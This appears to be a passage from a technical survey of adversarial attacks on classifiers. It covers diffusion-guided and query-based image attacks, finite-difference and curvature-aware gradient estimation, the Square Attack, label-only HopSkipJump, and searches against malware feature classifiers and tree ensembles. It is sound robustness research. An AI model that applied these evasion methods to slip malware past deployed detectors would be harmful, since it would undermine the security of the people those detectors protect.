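A diffusion model generates an image by starting from noise and removing a little of it at each step. The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) describes two ways to use this process in an attack. One adds the classifier's gradient to the denoising steps. The other runs ordinary PGD and uses the diffusion model after each step to pull the image back towards natural ones.

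*ScoreAdv* (Huang and Tang, 2025) uses the first design. It generates an image of the true class with a diffusion model and, after each denoising step, adds a multiple of the gradient of $\log p_t$, the classifier's log-probability for the wrong class. With full access to an ImageNet ResNet-50, it succeeded 97.6% of the time, compared with 94.4% for PGD. In a ten-model comparison, its images fooled the networks other than the ResNet-50 in 51.2% of cases on average, compared with 23.8% for PGD and 49.7% for AdvDiff, an earlier diffusion attack.

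The gap between Huang and Tang's attack and PGD overstates the benefit of the density model, because only PGD had to stay within a norm budget. The survey reports that one diffusion attack fooled the leading RobustBench models almost every time. That attack had no norm budget either, so its success rate measures a different kind of robustness and does not contradict the models' robust accuracy at 8/255.

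### A diffusion model guided by queries

In *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model*, Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) used a diffusion model to attack classifiers that return only probabilities. Their attack adds noise to a compressed version of the original image, then removes it in five steps. At each step, it queries the classifier to estimate which small change would help the attack, then makes that change. They attacked eleven undefended classifiers on 1,000 ImageNet images and measured image quality by FID, which compares the statistics of two sets of images. Lower values are better, and the clean images scored 57.8.

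With at most 720 queries per image, the best version without extra guidance lowered average accuracy from 89.4% to 12.1%, at an FID of 59.6. The strongest competing attack, which used surrogates and no queries, lowered it to 17.7% at an FID of 72.0. An earlier attack, AdvFlow, ran a similar search through a normalising flow but projected each image into a norm budget, so its results are easier to compare with those of ordinary robustness tests.

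Chen and colleagues also measured what the generative model contributes without the search. In one version it steers the image towards the classifier's second choice of class. In another, queries select a slightly altered text prompt for the model. The table gives accuracy under each combination, with a smaller number of queries:

| Attack | ResNet-50 | ViT-B | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Query search only | 20.8% | 24.0% | 59.9 |
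| Steering to second choice only | 85.2% | 88.8% | 59.5 |
| Altered prompt only | 67.9% | 76.7% | 58.3 |
| Search and steering | 14.2% | 17.3% | 63.2 |
| Search and altered prompt | 13.9% | 18.7% | 60.5 |

Steering towards another class barely lowers accuracy on its own, but it lowers accuracy by a further six or seven points when the search also follows the classifier's probabilities. Steering alone is the nearest modern counterpart to using the density term without the score, so its weak effect is discouraging. Much stronger steering would eventually change the label, but it would do so by changing what the image shows.

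### Kernels in many dimensions

Generative models replaced kernels for images because KDE needs far too much data when there are many features. For smooth densities, the usual guarantee is that the mean squared error shrinks in proportion to $n^{-4/(d+4)}$ with $n$ examples and $d$ features. Halving the error takes 2.8 times as many examples for two features and about 67 million times as many for 100. Biggio and colleagues summed over 50 files, which was too few to estimate the density over 100 keywords accurately. The term still worked because a search needs only a rough direction, and moving towards nearby benign files was good enough.

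With thousands of features, even the direction in which the density term pulls becomes poor. Take points with 3,072 independent, normally distributed entries of variance 1. The squared $\ell_2$ distance between two of them averages 6,144, with a standard deviation of about 157. With the kernel $e^{-\|x-x_i\|_2^2/h}$ and $h = 10$, an example whose squared distance is smaller by 157 gets over six million times the weight, so the nearest example dominates the sum. The sum is around $10^{-267}$, which rounds to zero in single precision. With $h = 6{,}000$, nearly every example has almost the same weight, and the term pulls towards the average of the data. Real images vary in fewer independent ways than this, but a term that pulls towards the average of many photographs still pulls towards a grey blur.

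### Distance and the true class

A density term lengthens the search path whenever the score already has a useful slope. Suppose the direction towards the benign data is at 60° to the steepest direction of a linear score, and the score and density parts of the gradient are equally long. The search then moves at 30° to the steepest direction and travels 15% farther to reach the boundary. This explains why the term hurt the attacks on linear SVMs. The 2014 chapter adds that the search may miss adversarial examples in regions without data, which matters most when the budget is tight.

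Those examples also count as failures of the classifier. To measure robust accuracy, the evaluator should first run the search without the density term, then repeat it with the term on inputs where it found no adversarial example, and count every adversarial example within the budget.

A strong density term can also change the input's true class. The "3" has already become a mixture of a 3 and a 7, and with a larger $\lambda$ and budget the search would produce a 7, which the classifier would label correctly. The same can happen with a generative model. Chen and colleagues found that strong steering lowered average accuracy to 6.1% but raised the FID to 67.4, and they warn that it can introduce features of the other class.

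FID cannot detect this problem, since a perfect picture of the wrong class looks natural. Conditioning the generative model on the original class does not solve it either, because the model may not have produced that class. Without a norm budget, people have to look at the images and confirm the true class. For malware, a benign-looking feature vector does not show that a working malicious file with those features exists.

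## Searching with queries and discrete changes instead of gradients

An attacker who can only submit inputs and read the scores can't run backpropagation. A decision tree has no useful gradient even for an attacker who knows every split. In both cases the attacker has to search using the classifier's outputs, and the search's efficiency depends mainly on the number of queries, each of which takes one forward pass.

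### Finite differences, one pixel at a time

The simplest replacement for a gradient is to nudge one entry up and down and see how the score changes. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, used these two estimates, where $e_i$ is 1 in entry $i$ and 0 elsewhere:

$$\hat g_i = \frac{f(x+he_i) - f(x-he_i)}{2h}, \qquad \hat h_i = \frac{f(x+he_i) - 2f(x) + f(x-he_i)}{h^2}$$

With only query access, an attacker can estimate the slope of the objective along one entry of the image $x$ from two queries, one with that entry slightly increased and one with it slightly decreased. A full gradient therefore takes 6,144 queries for a 32×32×3 image and 536,406 for a 299×299 colour photograph, whereas backpropagation, which requires full access to the model, takes two passes. Adding one query at $x$ itself to the slope queries is enough to estimate the curvature along every entry, which is the diagonal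 of the Hessian.

ZOO repeatedly picks 128 entries at random, estimates their partial derivatives with 256 queries and updates them, so it never computes a full gradient. It uses Carlini and Wagner's objective with log-probabilities in place of logits. Apart from rounding, this doesn't change the objective, because the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits.

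ZOO-Adam feeds the slopes to Adam. ZOO-Newton divides each slope by the estimated curvature, or uses the slope alone if the curvature is not positive. The table compares both with the Carlini–Wagner attack, which used exact gradients.

| Test | Carlini–Wagner, $\ell_2$ | ZOO-Adam: success, $\ell_2$, minutes | ZOO-Newton: success, $\ell_2$, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, untargeted | 1.48 | 100%, 1.50, 1.4 | 100%, 1.52, 2.8 |
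| MNIST, targeted | 2.01 | 98.9%, 1.99, 1.6 | 98.9%, 2.06, 2.1 |
| CIFAR-10, untargeted | 0.18 | 100%, 0.20, 3.4 | 100%, 0.24, 4.4 |
| CIFAR-10, targeted | 0.38 | 96.8%, 0.40, 4.0 | 97.0%, 0.54, 4.4 |

Newton was slower every time and found larger perturbations. This is not surprising on a ReLU network, because between kinks only the squared distance has curvature, and that curvature is the same for every pixel. Rounding also affects the estimated curvature far more than the estimated slope. Near a loss of 5, neighbouring single-precision numbers are about $5 \times 10^{-7}$ apart. With ZOO's $h$ of 0.0001, an error that large changes the estimated slope by about 0.002 and the estimated curvature by about 48. In the notes to the published code, *ZOO Attack*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues still recommend Newton for stability close to the solution, and a tuned Adam otherwise.

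The perturbations are nearly as small as those found with exact gradients, but finding them takes very many queries. On MNIST, the attack tries up to nine values of $c$ with 3,000 iterations each, which can take almost seven million queries for one image, although early stopping usually reduces this. On ImageNet, Chen and colleagues searched over a 32 by 32 noise image and enlarged it to fit the photograph. Using at most 384,000 queries per image, they fooled the network on 88.9% of images, with perturbations about three times as large as Carlini and Wagner's.

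### Random directions and the smoothed score

A search can also nudge all the pixels at once in a random direction $u$, with normally distributed entries, and average over $b$ directions:

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{f(x+\sigma u_j) - f(x)}{\sigma}\, u_j$$

On average, this estimate equals the gradient of the smoothed score, $f_\sigma(x)$, which is the mean of $f(x + \sigma u)$ over all directions $u$. Subtracting $f(x)$ doesn't change the average, because $u$ averages to zero, but it reduces the noise. Natural evolution strategies (NES) lead to the same formula by shifting the centre of a distribution of candidates to lower the candidates' average score.

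An attack can make progress by estimating the gradient from only a few directions. For a linear score with 3,072 inputs, the cosine between the gradient and an estimate from 50 random directions is about 0.13, so a short step along the estimate gains about 13% as much as an equal step along the gradient. With two queries per direction, the estimate gains roughly eight times as much per query as a full set of coordinate differences. Fifty random pixels would work about as well if all the slopes were of similar size, so the improvement comes from moving after every few queries, not from using random directions.

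Searching over fewer variables helps more. *AutoZOOM* (Tu, Ting et al., 2018) combines random directions with a smaller search space and reports at least 93% fewer queries than ZOO on average. *AdvMind* (2020) describes NES and its sign-only and curvature-based versions as interchangeable parts of one attack loop.

The smoothed score has a gradient even where $f$ jumps, because moving $x$ slides the bell curve gradually across the jump. The radius $\sigma$ then determines what the search can detect. Take a score with one input that is 1 around the starting point $x = 0$, drops to 0.4 at $x = 1$ and drops to 0 at $x = -4$. The label changes below 0.5 and the budget is 2, so only the drop at $x = 1$ is within reach. The true slope at 0 is zero. The smoothed slopes are as follows:

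| $\sigma$ | Probes that land beyond $x = 1$ | Slope of the smoothed score at 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.003% | −0.0003 |
| 0.5 | 2.3% | −0.065 |
| 1 | 16% | −0.145 |
| 2 | 31% | −0.079 |
| 5 | 42% | +0.011 |

With a radius of 0.25, only about one probe in 30,000 crosses the jump, so nearly every estimate is exactly zero. With a radius of 5, the larger but unreachable drop on the left outweighs the near one, and the search moves in the wrong direction. For a single jump, the slope is steepest when the radius $\sigma$ equals the distance to the jump. That distance is unknown, so it makes sense to try several radii on a few inputs and choose the smallest at which the probes' scores differ.

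### Curvature from queries

Three lines of work add curvature information to these estimates. Doing so is slightly easier to justify here than with exact gradients, for two reasons. Smoothing spreads out the kinks in a ReLU network's margin, which gives it curvature. For example, smoothing $|x|$ gives it a curvature of about $0.8/\sigma$ at zero. Estimating curvature from old query results also requires no new queries.

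Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Query-Efficient Black-Box Adversary with Zeroth-Order Natural Gradient Descent*, replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how fast the output probabilities change. In full, it equals the cross-entropy Hessian $J^{\top}SJ$ of a ReLU network. They approximate it from the true class alone:

$$\hat F = \hat s\, \hat s^{\top} + \gamma I, \qquad \hat s \approx \nabla \log p_y$$

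The queries that estimate the loss gradient also provide $\hat s$. Because $\hat F$ is an outer product plus a multiple of the identity, computing the step $\hat F^{-1}\hat g$ requires no large matrix arithmetic.

The table shows the average number of gradients or queries per successful attack. The tests with exact gradients used $\ell_\infty$ budgets of 0.2, 0.1 and 0.05, and the query tests used 0.4, 0.2 and 0.2.

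| Dataset | PGD, exact gradients | Natural gradient, exact gradients | NES, queries (success) | Natural gradient, queries (success) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4.88 | 2.12 | 1,243 (98.2%) | 523 (98.7%) |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.21 | 2.06 | 417 (98.9%) | 131 (99.2%) |
| ImageNet | 5.62 | 2.20 | 1,325 (94.6%) | 582 (97%) |

The natural gradient reduced the work needed by a similar factor in both settings, 2.0 to 2.6 with exact gradients and 2.3 to 3.2 with queries. This advantage may come from longer steps rather than from curvature. With two classes, $\hat s$ is parallel to the loss gradient, so the matrix changes only the length of the step. When the network is very confident, $\hat s$ is close to zero and the step is the ordinary gradient divided by $\gamma$, which was 0.01. A PGD attack with longer steps would also have needed fewer of them. The perturbation budgets in the query experiments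 are also very large, since 0.2 lets every pixel change by 51 of its 255 brightness steps.

Ye, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Hessian-Aware Zeroth-Order Optimization for Black-Box Adversarial Attack*, draw the random directions from a distribution shaped by an estimated inverse Hessian, so that the probes go further where the score is flat. They tested two estimates. One uses second differences along random directions:

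$$\tilde H = \frac{1}{b}\sum_{j=1}^{b} \frac{|f(x+\sigma u_j) + f(x-\sigma u_j) - 2f(x)|}{2\sigma^2}\, u_j u_j^{\top} + \lambda I$$

The absolute value keeps the matrix positive definite, but it treats downward curvature as upward. The other estimate is a diagonal matrix built from a running average of squared gradient estimates, much as in Adam. It needs no extra queries, but it measures the size of the slopes rather than how they change.

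The table gives the average number of queries at budgets of 0.05 for an ImageNet ResNet-50 and 0.2 for a small MNIST network. The success rate on ImageNet was above 99% throughout.

| Attack | ImageNet, untargeted | ImageNet, targeted | MNIST, untargeted (success) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 2,283 | 17,435 | 8,567 (81.6%) |
| Second differences | 2,259 | 12,257 | 5,000 (85.1%) |
| Squared slopes | 1,149 | 9,123 | 6,439 (90.4%) |
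| Squared slopes with descent check | 945 | 8,574 | 4,352 (91.9%) |

In the untargeted ImageNet test, measuring second differences reduced the number of queries by 1%, while rescaling by past slopes halved it. The descent check, which rejects a step that raises the loss and draws more directions before trying again, helped further without using curvature. On targeted attacks, second differences saved 30% of the queries, though squared slopes saved more.

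In May 2026, Qiu, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Zeroth-Order Hessian Approximation*, reduced the noise in such estimates. Their method, ZoVH, uses

$$\hat H = \frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\frac{f(x+\sigma u_k) - \bar f}{\sigma^2}\, u_k u_k^{\top}$$

where $\bar f$ is the average score of the $K$ probes. They prove that subtracting a constant close to this average minimises the variance when there are many inputs. Dividing by $\sigma^2$ amplifies noise more than the $\sigma$ in the gradient estimate does, so the radius is harder to set. The method also reuses the probes from the last few iterations, which adds samples for free but describes points the search has already left.

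They attacked a small convolutional MNIST network with three queries per iteration and counted iterations until the attack succeeded, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Iterations | Queries |
|---|---|---|
| Plain estimate | 1,629 | 4,887 |
| HiZOO, diagonal curvature | 1,045 | 3,135 |
| ZoAR, no curvature, probes from four iterations | 538 | 1,614 |
| ZoVH, current probes only | 536 | 1,608 |
| ZoVH, probes from four iterations | 403 | 1,209 |

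Comparing ZoAR with the last row best isolates the effect of curvature, since both methods subtract the average and reuse probes. Using curvature saved 25% of the queries, while the better gradient estimate alone had already saved 67%. *Zeroth-Order Optimization is Secretly Single-Step Policy Optimization* (2025), which introduced ZoAR, reports a 5.92-fold speed-up on a similar attack with a different update rule. The test gives no success rates, so it can't show whether using curvature finds adversarial examples for images on which other searches fail.

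ZoVH probably does not measure the network's curvature near the image. The Hessian of a network with 784 inputs has 307,720 separate entries, which twelve probes can't determine. The attack used $\sigma = 0.5$, so each probe moves an MNIST image by an $\ell_2$ distance of about 14, several times the size of a typical adversarial perturbation. The gradient and Hessian estimates also come from the same probes, so the final step is only a reweighted sum of the probe directions.

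*Zeroth-Order Randomized Subspace Newton Methods* (2022) estimates the Hessian within a few random directions and needs fewer iterations than earlier methods on strongly convex problems. Deep networks are not strongly convex, so such theory offers limited help. Curvature information helps query-based attacks slightly more reliably than it helps attacks with exact gradients, provided it comes from queries the attack has already made. Extra queries to measure curvature are rarely worthwhile on images, and a search that estimates no derivatives has done better than any of these methods.

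### Random search: the Square Attack

That search is the random component of AutoAttack. Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019), in *Square Attack*, propose one change at a time and keep it only if the margin falls. For an $\ell_\infty$ budget the attack runs as follows:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each shifted by $+\varepsilon$ or $-\varepsilon$ in every colour channel.
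2. Pick a square at a random position and choose a sign for each colour channel.
3. Shift the pixels in the square to that edge of the budget and query the classifier.
4. If the margin is lower than the best so far, keep the change. Otherwise discard it.
5. Repeat with smaller squares as the run goes on, and stop when the label is wrong.

If the margin is 2.0 and a proposed square lowers it to 1.7, the attack keeps the change and tries the next square from there. If the next square raises the margin to 1.9, the attack undoes it, having used one query. On a 224 by 224 image, the squares start at 50 pixels wide and shrink to 3 pixels wide after 8,000 queries.

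Most of the efficiency comes from the shape of the proposed changes. Convolutional networks apply small square filters, and changing a solid block of pixels with one sign shifts many filter outputs in the same direction. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, changing scattered pixels with independent signs took 401 queries on average, changing squares with independent signs took 153, and changing squares with one sign per channel took 73. Starting the last version from random noise instead of stripes raised its average to 91. On a VGG network, the stripes alone fooled the classifier on at least half the images.

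The table compares attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, with a budget of 0.05 and at most 10,000 queries. Averages cover only successful attacks.

| Attack | How it proposes changes | ResNet-50: queries (failures) | Inception v3: queries (failures) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bandits | Gradient estimate that reuses earlier estimates | 727 (1.4%) | 957 (3.4%) |
| DFO-CMA | Evolution strategy that learns which directions vary together | 270 (0.0%) | 630 (0.8%) |
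| SignHunter | Flips the signs of blocks of pixels | 129 (0.1%) | 471 (1.0%) |
| Square Attack | Random squares | 73 (0.0%) | 197 (0.3%) |

DFO-CMA belongs with the curvature methods because its learned covariance acts much like an inverse Hessian, as Ye and colleagues note. It needed over three times as many queries as random squares. Ye and colleagues' best method took 945 queries on a ResNet-50 at the same budget, though not on the same images.

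Averaging query counts over only the successful attempts can hide an attack's advantage. With an $\ell_2$ budget of 5 on Inception v3, the Square Attack averaged 1,100 queries and the SimBA attack averaged 651, but SimBA failed on 35.5% of images and the Square Attack on 7.1%. On the images that every tested attack broke, the Square Attack averaged 352 queries and SimBA 647.

Because the Square Attack does not use gradients, it can also expose gradient masking. Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues in $\ell_2$, a norm it had not been trained for. With perturbations limited to a norm of 2.5, PGD with exact gradients and 100 restarts reduced accuracy to 36.0%, while one run of the Square Attack reduced it to 2.4%. Bandits, which estimates gradients from queries, reduced it only to 32.4%, so withholding the exact gradient does not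 explain the difference. In $\ell_\infty$ at 0.3, where the network is strong, the Square Attack reduced accuracy to 88.25%, close to the 88.13% achieved by the best attack with full access to the network. It needed up to a million queries per image (50 restarts of up to 20,000 each).

A rule that accepts only improvements has two weaknesses. If the classifier rounds its probabilities so that small changes leave the score identical, the attack discards every proposal. If the classifier's outputs are random, one lucky score becomes the value to beat, and the attack then rejects real improvements. Averaging several queries per proposal addresses the second problem but increases the number of queries proportionally.

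### Searching with labels alone

Label-only attacks start from an input that is already misclassified and move towards the original image, because queries near the original nearly always return the same label.

The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues takes a random step that keeps the distance to the original input constant, then a small step towards it. It keeps the new point only if the classifier still mislabels it. It shortens its steps when too many proposals fail and lengthens them when most succeed. Each query reveals only whether the label is wrong, and the attack often needs hundreds of thousands of queries. Zhao and colleagues also point out that the method has no guarantee of convergence.

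HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright introduced in 2019, gets more from each label by probing where labels differ:

1. Use binary search along the line from the misclassified point to the original image to find the boundary. Ten queries locate it to within a thousandth of the line.
2. Send out random probes from there. Add up the directions that give a wrong label and subtract those that give the right one.
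3. Step in the resulting direction, away from the boundary, and halve the step until the label is wrong.
4. Go back to step 1.

Step 2 estimates the gradient of a smoothed step function. This estimate fails far from a jump, for the reason shown in the earlier table, but it works at the boundary because about half the probes land on each side. With 100 probes in 3,072 dimensions and a locally flat boundary, the cosine between the estimate and the true direction is about 0.14, compared with 0.18 if the probes returned full scores. Hiding the scores therefore reduces the accuracy of each estimate by only about a fifth.

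The standard settings use $100\sqrt{t}$ probes in iteration $t$. Ten iterations take about 2,200 probes and 30 take about 11,200, plus the queries for steps 1 and 3. The attack has an adversarial example from the start, so its success rate means little without a distance budget. Evaluators should report the distance reached after a fixed number of queries.

### Discrete features and genetic search

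For keyword counts or program features, a gradient may exist but point to inputs that do not. Rounding the result of a continuous search can undo the change or produce an invalid file. Biggio and colleagues instead suggest listing the feasible neighbours $z$ of the current point and moving to the one best aligned with the downhill direction:

$$\max_{z}\; \frac{-\nabla F(x)^{\top}(z - x)}{\|z-x\|_2}$$

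Suppose the slopes of the classifier's score with respect to three keyword counts are −0.3, 0.5 and −0.1. Adding one of the first keyword lowers the score by 0.3 over a distance of 1. Inserting an object that adds one of the first keyword and two of the third lowers the score by 0.5, but only by 0.22 per unit of Euclidean distance. The gradient is accurate only for small changes, and adding a whole keyword may not be a small change, so it is safer to query the classifier on the best few neighbours before moving.

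Without a gradient, a greedy search has to query every neighbour of the current input for each change it makes. A file with 100 counts that can only rise has 100 neighbours, so 50 changes take 5,000 queries. The search also stops when no single change helps, even if two changes together would.

A genetic search can escape local optima because it keeps many candidates, including some that are not the best. It rates each one with a fitness function, usually the classifier's score, then combines the features of good candidates, adds random changes and repeats. The fitness function can include a density term, and for malware it should give the worst value to any file that no longer works. A population of 50 over 20 generations takes 1,000 queries. Andriushchenko and colleagues note that a genetic attack has lowered robust accuracy on defences that use randomness or discrete steps. If the searcher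 knows the model and only one step of it is discrete, BPDA usually takes far less computation.

### Exact search on trees and nearest neighbours

Tree ensembles and nearest-neighbour classifiers have a simple structure that someone with full access can search directly.

A decision tree's output changes only when a feature crosses one of the tree's thresholds. Together, the thresholds of all the trees divide the input space into boxes within which the ensemble's score is constant. Finding the point in a box closest to the input only requires clipping each feature to the box's range. Suppose three trees vote "malicious" if $x_1 > 5$, $x_2 > 3$ and $x_1 > 2$ respectively, and the majority wins. The input (6, 4) gets three malicious votes. The thresholds create six boxes, and the nearest one with a benign majority contains (5, 3), a change of 1 in each feature.

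The number of boxes can grow exponentially with the number of features, so an exact search uses the same kind of solver as for ReLU networks, with an on/off variable for each threshold. For large forests, a heuristic search moves from box to box by pushing one feature at a time just past its nearest threshold. In the example, the first crossing lowers the score from three votes to two and the second lowers it to one, but an attacker who sees only labels would see no change after the first.

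For a classifier that copies the label of the single nearest training example, the search is a set of convex problems. An input $z$ is closer to $b$, an example of another class, than to $a$, an example of its own class, when

$$2(a-b)^{\top}z \le \|a\|_2^2 - \|b\|_2^2$$

which is linear in $z$. For each $b$, the search finds the closest $z$ that satisfies this for every $a$, then keeps the best answer over all $b$. It has to include every $a$. If the original class has examples at 0 and 3 on a line and the other class has one at 4, an input at 1 must travel to 3.5. A search that compared 4 only with the nearest example, 0, would stop at 2, where the example at 3 still determines the label. Classifiers that poll several neighbours need many more combinations, and there a heuristic search is usually the only practical option.

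Šrndić and Laskov attacked a forest of decision trees through a smooth surrogate model. This is sensible when the attacker has no access to the trees, but otherwise the surrogate adds a source of error for no benefit.

### Choosing a method

| Access | Classifier | Method to try first | Queries per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Network | Gradient attack, then the Square Attack | Up to 10,000 for the second |
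| Full | Trees or nearest neighbour | Exact solver, or a heuristic if it is too slow | Not applicable |
| Scores | Smooth, about 20 features | Finite differences with BFGS | About 40 per gradient |
| Scores | Image network | Square Attack | Tens to hundreds if undefended, far more if defended |
| Scores | Discrete features | Greedy search over neighbours, then genetic search | Thousands |
| Labels | Any with continuous inputs | HopSkipJump | Thousands to tens of thousands |

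An attacker with fewer than about 100 queries who can train a surrogate should try transferred examples first and use the queries to check them. In a robustness measurement with full access to the model, a query is just a forward pass, so 10,000 queries take about as much computation as 5,000 gradients. These queries are best used on the inputs that the gradient attack failed to break.
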